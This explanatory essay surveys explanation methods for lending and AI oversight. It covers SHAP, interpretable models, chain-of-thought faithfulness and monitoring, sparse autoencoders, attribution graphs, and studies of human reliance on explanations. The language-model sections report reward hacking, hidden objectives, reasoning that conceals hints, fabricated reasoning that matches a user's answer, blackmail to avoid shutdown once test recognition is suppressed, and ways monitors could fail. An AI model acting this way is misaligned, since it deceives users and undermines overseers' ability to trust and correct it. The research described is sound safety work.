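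The result requires a type of model flexible enough to include both constructions, such as ordinary neural networks, and a baseline that includes cases some distance from the applicant. As a worst-case result, it rules out a guarantee that covers every possible model, but SHAP might still work well on the models that training usually produces.

The experiments make that escape less likely, at least for small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range to see how each network responded, then tried to infer those responses from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing on almost all the datasets. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

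This looks like the opposite of FinRegLab's result, in which SHAP did well on credit data and LIME did little better than chance. Much of the conflict is probably because the two studies tested different things, though their models and data differed too. FinRegLab looked for the inputs that separated refused applicants from accepted ones, and this comparison with other people is close to what SHAP calculates. Bilodeau and colleagues examined what a small change would do for one person, which is what LIME and gradients focus on.

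Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then testing it directly on the model. A single run can show whether one fewer missed payment would change a refusal. Broader questions take more runs. For ten inputs, the researchers calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of cases in which a small change matters, with no false alarms, provided that the model's output cannot change too abruptly. A bank can easily run a scoring model that many times. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the same approach would not work for a photograph in which every pixel is an input.

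### Rudin's case for readable models

These tests would be unnecessary if people could understand the model without a separate explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

Her central argument is that a post hoc explanation cannot match the model completely, because a perfect match would make the original model redundant. If a simple stand-in agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users don't know which ones. Even close agreement may rest on different inputs. Rudin's example is the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may instead have used age and criminal history,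 which are correlated with race. Race would then be in the position of x2, an input that predicts the output although the model never reads it. (That would not make the scores fair.)

This argument is strong against a simple model that stands in for a complex one. It doesn't apply to every statement about a single decision, since "with one fewer missed payment you would have got the loan" can be completely true of a neural network. Rudin objects that such counterfactuals are insufficient, because a judge who knows something missing from the database, such as the circumstances of a crime, can't tell from them how far to adjust the score.

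Complicated scores are also prone to clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error, and an outsider will struggle to spot its effect on the score.

Rudin argues that readable models usually don't sacrifice accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared columns. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 per cent when the data were held fixed. Understanding the models helped her team to correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the method did. On records from Broward County in Florida, three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS.

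The COMPAS comparison shows less than it seems to because, by Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Matching it is good evidence against paying for a secret model but weak evidence about complex machine learning, for which her other comparisons are more relevant. The FICO challenge also supports her argument. FinRegLab's larger credit study supports it only in part, because complexity did improve accuracy there. But one company's 20-input model closed much of the gap, which suggests that some of the accuracy readable models appear to lose is lost because people don't try hard enough to build good ones.

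Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect good readable models. A limited dataset often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. That makes it worth searching for one, but the search can be hard and may not succeed. Finding the best short list of rules means weighing errors against length over an enormous number of candidates, and many organisations lack staff who can do it.

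### Pictures, text and the limits of reading

The case for readable models is weaker when the inputs mean nothing individually. An applicant can understand a rule about missed payments but not one about the brightness of a single pixel. Rudin accepts that interpretability needs a different definition for pictures and describes networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-colored sparrows in the training pictures. The network calculates the label from a weighted sum of these similarities, so the explanation is part of the calculation. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from.

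The sum is readable, but a neural network still calculates each similarity. A user can see that the network matched two throats, but not whether it compared their colour, their texture or the background behind them. This explanation is much less informative than the lender's three weights, but better than a saliency map, which can be nearly the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", as Rudin shows with a picture of a dog.

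Words are readable units, but text contains too many of them, and their meaning depends on the words around them. A formula with one weight per word would be readable in principle, but it could not distinguish "paid, not late" from "late, not paid". Large language models are accurate because they capture such dependencies, and nobody has a set of three rules that can replace one.

Tables can also be too large for readers to follow. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that anyone could understand a prediction with hundreds of contributing inputs, so a linear model with all of FinRegLab's inputs would be useless to most applicants. Krishna and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a supposedly interpretable model made people worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes. A readable model ensures that a true explanation exists, but whether people can use it has to be tested separately.

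Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban opaque models wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, and the milder one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The milder rule seems the better start for lending, because regulators would see the size of the trade-off instead of assuming there is none. A lender in FinRegLab's position would have to disclose how much less accurate a 20-input model was than its best one, and defend the difference.

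## Can large language models be explained from their stated reasoning or their internals?

Nobody can yet replace a large language model with a short list of readable rules, so an explanation of its output has to come from its chain of thought or its internal activity. The chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning text the model writes before its answer. Anyone can read this text, but it may omit what produced the answer. The internal activity contains the whole computation, but people need further tools to interpret it.

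### Testing stated reasoning with a hint

Suppose a lender asks a language model to read application files and recommend decisions. One file contains a note from the branch manager: "I expect we'll refuse this one." The model recommends refusal, and its chain of thought discusses two missed payments but not the note. When the lender deletes the note and runs the file again several times, the model recommends approval each time, so the note made the difference.

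Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. For example, if a hint changes 40 out of 200 answers and the model acknowledges it in 10 of those 40 cases, the faithfulness rate is 25 per cent. The other 160 answers don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them.

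Anthropic's study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six types of hint.

| Type of hint | What researchers might add to the question |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A professor's opinion that the answer is B |
| Consistency | An earlier reply, attributed to the model, that chose B |
| Visual pattern | A mark beside the right option in each worked example |
| Metadata | A data field that lists B as the answer |
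| Grader hacking | Marking code that accepts only B |
| Unethical information | A statement that someone got the answer, B, without permission |

The study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models trained to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not a sign of a faithful one. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the acknowledgement rates modestly before the gains levelled off. When training led a model to exploit hints for a higher reward, the model acknowledged them less than 2 per cent of the time.

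Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers on 498 questions, using the same six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged consistency hints least often (35.5 per cent), followed by sycophancy hints (53.9 per cent). A model's developer and training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. The low rates from 2025 therefore do not apply to every reasoning model, and a buyer would need results for the specific model it is considering.

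Small differences between studies mean little, because the results depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. Differences in scoring alone might explain a gap of ten points between studies, but not the gap between 25 and 90 per cent.

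Which text the user sees also matters. Keyword searches found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a lender whose vendor shows only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

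A good score on the hint test shows only that a model acknowledges the kinds of influence that researchers planted. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A lender that tested the model only with harmful hints would have greatly overestimated how often it acknowledges hints in general.

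Models also give unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for it in ordinary test questions, partly by checking for contradictions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether applicant A is a worse risk than applicant B and when asked whether B is a worse risk than A, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real basis for the answer. Reasoning models did better than others on these checks but were not entirely faithful.

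### Monitoring reasoning that is incomplete

A chain of thought that omits some influences can still reveal others. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* for using it to monitor AI agents. An automated monitor would read an agent's reasoning and flag suspicious passages, so that the operator could block the action or examine it more closely. The reasoning can be incomplete as long as it contains a warning sign when something is wrong, and it often has. For example, models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" before doing so.

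Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect such signs. First, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Second, the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, sometimes makes writing it out necessary. For each word, a transformer passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers. It can send a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing a word and then reading it. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the last therefore has to pass through the text.

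This argument is much stronger for a complicated cyberattack than for a loan decision. A model can probably compare three facts about an applicant without writing anything, so the decisive step need not appear in the text. The hint tests have the opposite limitation because they mostly use simple questions. Korbak and colleagues point out that such tests don't show whether a model writes out its reasoning from habit or because it has to. A model that leaves a hint out of its reasoning on a quiz question might still be unable to carry out a long plan without writing it down.

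Monitoring may also stop working as developers change their methods. Training that rewards only the final result may let the text drift from readable English. Rewarding the written reasoning itself, for instance for being short or inoffensive, may make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. New architectures might let models reason at length without producing text. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them before training or releasing a model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two inexpensive measures, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). In September 2026, OpenAI said that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially less monitorable than that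 of earlier models, The Stack reported.

Regulators should be careful about requiring companies to show users a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend this, because publishing the reasoning would create legal and reputational pressure to train models to write reasoning that looks safe. A lender might then receive reasoning that leaves out anything embarrassing, and a monitor would lose the evidence it needs to detect problems.

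### Breaking activity into features

Methods that examine a model's internals don't rely on what it writes. Their first difficulty is that a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread across many neurons that also help represent other concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to separate these concepts. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the aim as a sparse, linear reconstruction of the model's activity.

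The autoencoder takes x, the list of numbers at one point in the model, and calculates

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Here f lists the strength of each feature, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. The second line rebuilds x from the features, and x̂ is the result. W, b, V and c are numbers that the autoencoder learns by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a penalty, λ, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild x from only a few features.

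Suppose x contains two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features, A, B and C, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly from A at strength 3 and B at strength 4, which total 7, or from C alone at strength 5. The penalty favours C because its total strength is lower. C is the right feature if the model has a single concept of "late payment" in that direction. But the model may store "late" and "payment" separately, in which case the autoencoder has merged two concepts, and the mistake can't be detected from the reconstruction because it is exact either way.

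The penalty also distorts the strengths. With λ at 0.4, the total is lowest when C is 4.8 instead of 5. Rajamanoharan and colleagues redesigned the autoencoder to reduce the penalty's side effects.

Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is strongly active and looking for what the passages have in common. The label is a guess and can fail, as the label for words starting with S did.

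### Do the features earn their cost?

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that a simple baseline, a linear probe, beat sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's 2025 test on harmful prompts. Researchers build a probe by collecting prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless and fitting one weight to each number in the model's activity, much like the lender's score but with thousands of inputs. The team compared the two methods on prompts unlike those in the training set. The probes also needed far fewer resources.

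*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods achieved similar results. This weakens one possible argument for sparse autoencoders, that they might reveal a problem nobody suspected, while a probe finds only what someone has already labelled. The study leaves open whether autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

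In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined the more basic question of whether the features are the right ones. Nobody knows the right answer for a real language model, so they made artificial data from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered 9 per cent of those features. This result means that an auditor shouldn't treat a list of features as an inventory of what a model represents. The 9 per cent figure may not apply to Anthropic's features, though, because artificial data may be harder or easier to untangle than a real model's activity.

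### From Dallas to Austin

A feature shows what may be active inside the model, but not what role it plays. An attribution graph is meant to show how features combine to produce an output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin".

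The researchers first trained a stand-in for the parts of the model that process each word. It has 30 million features like those of a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the outputs of the model's layers rather than to rebuild activity at a single point. They ran the prompt through the stand-in and added correction terms wherever it differed from the real model. They copied the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without trying to explain them.

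Next they calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer, removed the weak connections, and grouped similar features by hand. In the simplified graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Both groups then promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

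The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested it on the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are much better evidence than a plausible diagram because they show that the intermediate step affects the answer.

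Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even their successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model did, and they chose their published examples from the successes. A trained person can usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting the tests on the real model.

They also used the graphs to check a chain of thought. In one prompt, the user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and claimed to have got 4. Without a calculator, Claude can't compute this cosine directly. The graph showed it working backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it presented as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written steps changed to match. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, Claude did the calculation and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

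The hint test can only show indirectly that a model used a hint, but here the researchers could trace how it did so. However, they had a clear guess about what they would find, and an auditor looking at an unfamiliar prompt might not have one. The graph also couldn't show why the model attended to the user's answer, because the method doesn't explain attention.

### Searching for a hidden objective

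Anthropic made the auditor's problem more realistic in a 2025 exercise. Its researchers trained a model on invented documents about reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. The documents described reward models as having odd biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the model to exploit these biases without disclosing them. Teams searched for the hidden objective, some with access to the model's internals and some without. This appears to be the exercise that Amodei described, in which several teams succeeded and some used interpretability tools.

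The result shows that people can find a hidden fault in a language model. It is weaker evidence about routine audits, because this model had a fault to find, and other hidden faults may leave fewer traces.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model with attribution graphs. They found a feature for the supposed biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the subject. When they removed the conversation format and left only the text, it was active in 1 of 100. Suppressing this and related features changed the model's behaviour. In answers to a question about law schools, for example, added advice to call the emergency services fell from 42 per cent of samples to 6 per cent, and added advice to vote fell from 56 per cent to zero.

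The hidden objective contributed to the chocolate, but stronger routes in the graph led to it without passing through the objective's features, probably because training had rewarded chocolate directly. An auditor who found the objective and assumed it explained every odd recipe would have been mostly wrong about the chocolate one.

### Words the model doesn't write

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a cheaper way to read a model's internals in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens turns the activity at any point into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to write, either immediately or later. The formula is

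lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the activity at one layer. Each layer has its own J, a table of numbers that estimates how a small change in h would affect the model's final layer. The researchers calculated J by averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts, so that it would reflect the activity's general effect rather than its role in one sentence. Norm rescales the result, W converts it into a score for every word or word fragment the model can write, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

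Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that when researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8. The lens showed "spider" partway through Claude's processing, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

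Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the lens in several audits. In one scenario, the model acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and when the researchers removed the patterns for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7 per cent) and declined in the rest. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising a test, which matters to anyone who relies on behavioural tests.

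They also tried the lens on the model from the hidden-objective exercise. It showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies, even to ordinary questions such as a multiplication problem, but never showed them for a comparison model without the objective. The researchers knew which two words to count, but someone with no suspicion would have seen them in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "prompt" and might have overlooked them.

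The lens can miss some of the model's processing, which matters for lending. The patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's activity, and the model seems to use practised skills without them. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but kept writing fluent Spanish. A model that had learned to habitually mark down applicants from certain districts could perhaps do so without any revealing word appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring. It also works best for concepts with a one-word name, and some of its lists make no sense to a reader.

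### What a regulator or lender could obtain

A regulator could reasonably ask a developer for evidence about particular behaviours, such as how often a named model acknowledges each type of hint, how much misconduct a monitor catches from its chain of thought, and whether its conduct changes when researchers suppress signs that it has recognised a test. Another laboratory with access to the model could repeat these measurements.

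An audit that finds no fault is weaker evidence than one that finds a fault. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit catches a quarter of such faults and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a fault falls only from 10 per cent to about 7.7 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues think their own method would probably miss important problems too. Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about the field are hard to dismiss on this point, and Amodei's hope of a reliable scan has not yet been realised.

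A lender can't yet fully explain why a language model refused a particular applicant. The model's chain of thought may omit the factor that decided the outcome. An attribution graph requires access to the model's internals and explains only one word of output at a time. If attribution graphs worked as often on loan files as on Anthropic's mostly short prompts, 1,000 refusals would produce about 250 useful graphs. Analysts would spend 250 to 500 hours on those, and about 750 applicants would still have no explanation.

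The lender could establish something narrower by changing a fact in the file and running the model again, many times because its answers vary. If the model refuses the applicant in 92 of 100 runs with two missed payments, and in 15 of 100 with one, the lender can truthfully write that the second missed payment made a refusal much more likely. Before calling this the principal reason, the lender would still have to test the many other facts in a file several pages long.

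Keeping the language model out of the decision is safer. It could extract the income, missed payments and job tenure from the applicant's documents, and a clerk could check each entry. The lender's formula would then calculate the score, and its weights would provide the reasons for the refusal.

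## Do explanations help people oversee a model's decisions?

Even if a lender's explanations are faithful, they may not help people make better decisions. Whether they help depends on what people use them for. A loan officer checks one case for errors, an auditor looks for faults across thousands of decisions, and a refused applicant wants to contest the decision. The best-known experiments are on the loan officer's task, and their results are mostly disappointing.

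### Catching an error in one case

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of flats, most of them with help from a model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and only some participants saw its weights, but its predictions were the same for everyone. People who saw the two-input model's weights were best at predicting its output. On ordinary flats, however, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its weights, even though adjusting the model's prices made the estimates less accurate on average.

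The test also included flats with odd layouts. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but not among participants who also read a warning about the unusual combination of rooms.

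Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the flat itself. Loan officers may cope better, because they know lending better than most online workers know property. If they cope no better, a lender would gain more from flagging unusual applications than from displaying the model's formula.

Other researchers had often found that explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in that evidence. In the studies they reviewed, the AI was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. In one study, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 51 per cent accuracy on their own and 75 per cent with the AI's help, which was still below the 87 per cent the AI reached alone.

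Bansal's team therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 online workers. When judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, workers who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score did better than either people or the AI alone. Highlighting the words behind the answer did not improve their results further, and explanations written by a person did not significantly help either. On the beer reviews and on law-school admission questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to raise workers' accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, the explanations helped people catch the AI's errors, which is closer to what DARPA's programme had reported. Bansal and colleagues suggest that those errors were easier to see.

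Total accuracy can hide such a change. The AI judged 42 of the 50 beer reviews correctly and 8 wrongly. Suppose explanations raise the share of its correct answers that people accept from 95 to 96 per cent, and the share of its wrong answers they accept from 40 to 45 per cent. On average, each person would then judge about 0.4 more reviews correctly when the AI is right, and about 0.4 fewer when it is wrong. Total accuracy would barely change, although people would have become worse at catching the AI's errors.

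In a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues had 457 clinicians in 13 US states diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one, and about half also saw images meant to explain the predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar comparison in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans.

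| Task | People alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Respiratory failure, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

In every row, the AI's answer made more difference than the explanation. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so even their small final gain, which was not statistically significant, might have come from looking at the scan again.

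The bottom row matters most for oversight. Explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians had lost by using the biased model. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a modest benefit is possible but a full recovery is very unlikely. Unfaithful explanations can't fully account for the small recovery. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images showed clinicians that the biased models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

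*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a better result, but its participants saw only correct advice, so an explanation that made people agree with everything would also have done well. The evidence from medicine is also weak, since the systematic review on imaging rated only eight studies, or 15.7 per cent, at low risk of bias.

### When a language model writes the explanation

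A language model's written reasons can read like advice from a colleague, unlike highlighted words and images, which look like machine output. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested such reasons in a field experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. The 228 participants (72 experts and 156 non-experts, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute) screened 48 real proposals for health innovations. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and others also read its reasons. Over 3,002 decisions, the written reasons made people follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions.

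Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes what appears to be a later version of these findings, one less favorable to explanations. There, recommendations without reasons improved people's decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not, because people too readily rejected proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. In the 2025 version, both groups did better than people who worked alone. In both versions, adding reasons increased compliance but not the quality of decisions. Quality here is judged by the panel's opinion, because nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded.

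*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that written explanations made people rely on the AI more, but their accuracy hardly changed. Much of the additional reliance was on questions that the AI got wrong, although this finding comes from an exploratory analysis, which is weaker evidence than a planned test. Participants spent much longer on the most persuasive explanations, so time spent is not a good measure of scrutiny.

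A confidence score may help people oversee an AI better than a written explanation does, but the evidence is not yet firm. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study that showed participants the AI's answer and its explanation in stages, to measure the effect of each. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), a blog post about the study, participants caught 16.2 per cent of the AI's mistakes when they had a written explanation and 37.5 per cent when they had only its estimated probability of being right. The post adds that the differences among the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = .055). If the four kinds were equally good, differences at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 18. The researchers' conclusion that the best support depends on the task is safer than the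 claim that confidence scores work better than written explanations.

### When is an explanation worth checking?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason for these mixed results. In this account, people decide whether to check an AI's answer or accept it by weighing the effort of checking against what they could gain. An explanation reduces overreliance if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task alone.

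Suppose an AI claims that 47 + 38 + 26 + 59 = 170 and explains that 47 + 38 = 85, 85 + 26 = 111 and 111 + 59 = 170. To check the explanation, a person has to do all three additions, which is the whole task. Now suppose it claims that 8,633 is not a prime number, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. Without the explanation, a person might have to try 24 prime numbers before finding that 89 divides it exactly, but checking the explanation takes only one multiplication.

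A simplified version of the account is that people check when

cost of checking < chance of an error × cost of missing it

Suppose one score in 20 is wrong, and each missed error creates 200 minutes of later work for the loan officer. Checking then saves at most 10 minutes per application on average. If a full review of the file takes 30 minutes, the officer will accept every score. An explanation that takes four minutes to check makes checking worthwhile, but one that takes 25 minutes does not. If a missed error created 800 minutes of work, checking would save up to 40 minutes per application, and the officer would review each file even without an explanation.

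Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could solve easily without help, the highlighted path did not change how often they accepted a wrong exit. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, the path reduced overreliance, as the account predicts. The researchers had also expected a benefit on mazes of 25 by 25 squares but did not find one, so solving a maze may have to take quite a lot of effort before an explanation makes a difference. In later experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check than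 when it was harder to check, such as a path given in words ("left, up, right"). Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

This is the clearest evidence that explanations can improve oversight, but the mazes were ideal for the purpose because anyone who follows the path to a wall knows that the answer is wrong. An explanation of a loan score seldom offers such proof. An officer who reads that two missed payments lowered the score can quickly check the payment record and catch a false entry. But the officer can't check whether 60 points is the right penalty for a missed payment, because that depends on how thousands of other borrowers behaved. If the account is right, explanations will help officers catch wrong inputs but not wrong weights.

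It fits the results on beer reviews well. People needed about 17 seconds to read and judge a review, so highlighted words could save very little effort. Jabbour's trial fits less easily, because a clinician could see at a glance that the model was relying on the patient's bones. One possible reason is that a clinician who noticed the fault and rejected the model's answer still had to make the diagnosis alone, which took as much effort as before. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, a study of clinical decision support, also argues that some clinicians would need substantial time to understand a model, and few hospital wards have time to spare.

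Effort cannot fully explain the results either. Bansal's team and the language-model studies found that explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, which wouldn't happen if people merely skipped explanations that were too hard to check. Explanations evidently persuade people as well as inform them, and a reader who doesn't check an explanation is persuaded without being informed.

Higher stakes only partly reduce people's reliance on wrong AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions for which the AI's advice was always wrong. People with access to the AI were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes, participants followed the AI less and declined to answer more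 often, though still far less often than people who had no AI. The experiments did not vary the explanation given with the advice, but they show how strongly people tend to follow wrong advice, which any explanation would have to counter.

Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before the explanation appears. Vasconcelos's team describes an earlier study in which such measures made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so they did no better overall than people without the measures. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked least. A lender that chose software by asking its loan officers which version they preferred might therefore buy the less effective one.

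### Auditing a system across many cases

Some faults, most importantly discrimination, are hard to see in any one case. Suppose a lender refuses 36 per cent of younger applicants and 30 per cent of equally reliable older ones. Each refusal may look reasonable to the officer who handles it. But with 5,000 applicants in each group, the six-percentage-point gap is more than six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

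The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair for a loan or a job. One group worked alone, another used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans.

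Both AIs displayed a grade for each characteristic. The generic AI put plus signs beside "male", for example, and minus signs beside "female", while the fair AI gave gender and nationality no weight. The researchers also told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals followed it as readily as the fair one. People working without an AI slightly favoured women, while those using the generic AI discriminated against them. Everyone who used an AI saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped or harmed, only that explanations and a warning together did not prevent discrimination.

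An auditor could have done much more with the same display than a professional using it, who could only choose between the two applicants on the screen. The minus signs beside "female" would be good grounds for withdrawing the generic AI. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team found a fault in their own model by reading the same weights that distracted their participants. They noticed that the model put too high a value on additional bathrooms, and used this to design the misleading flats. They point out that this would have been harder with an unreadable model.

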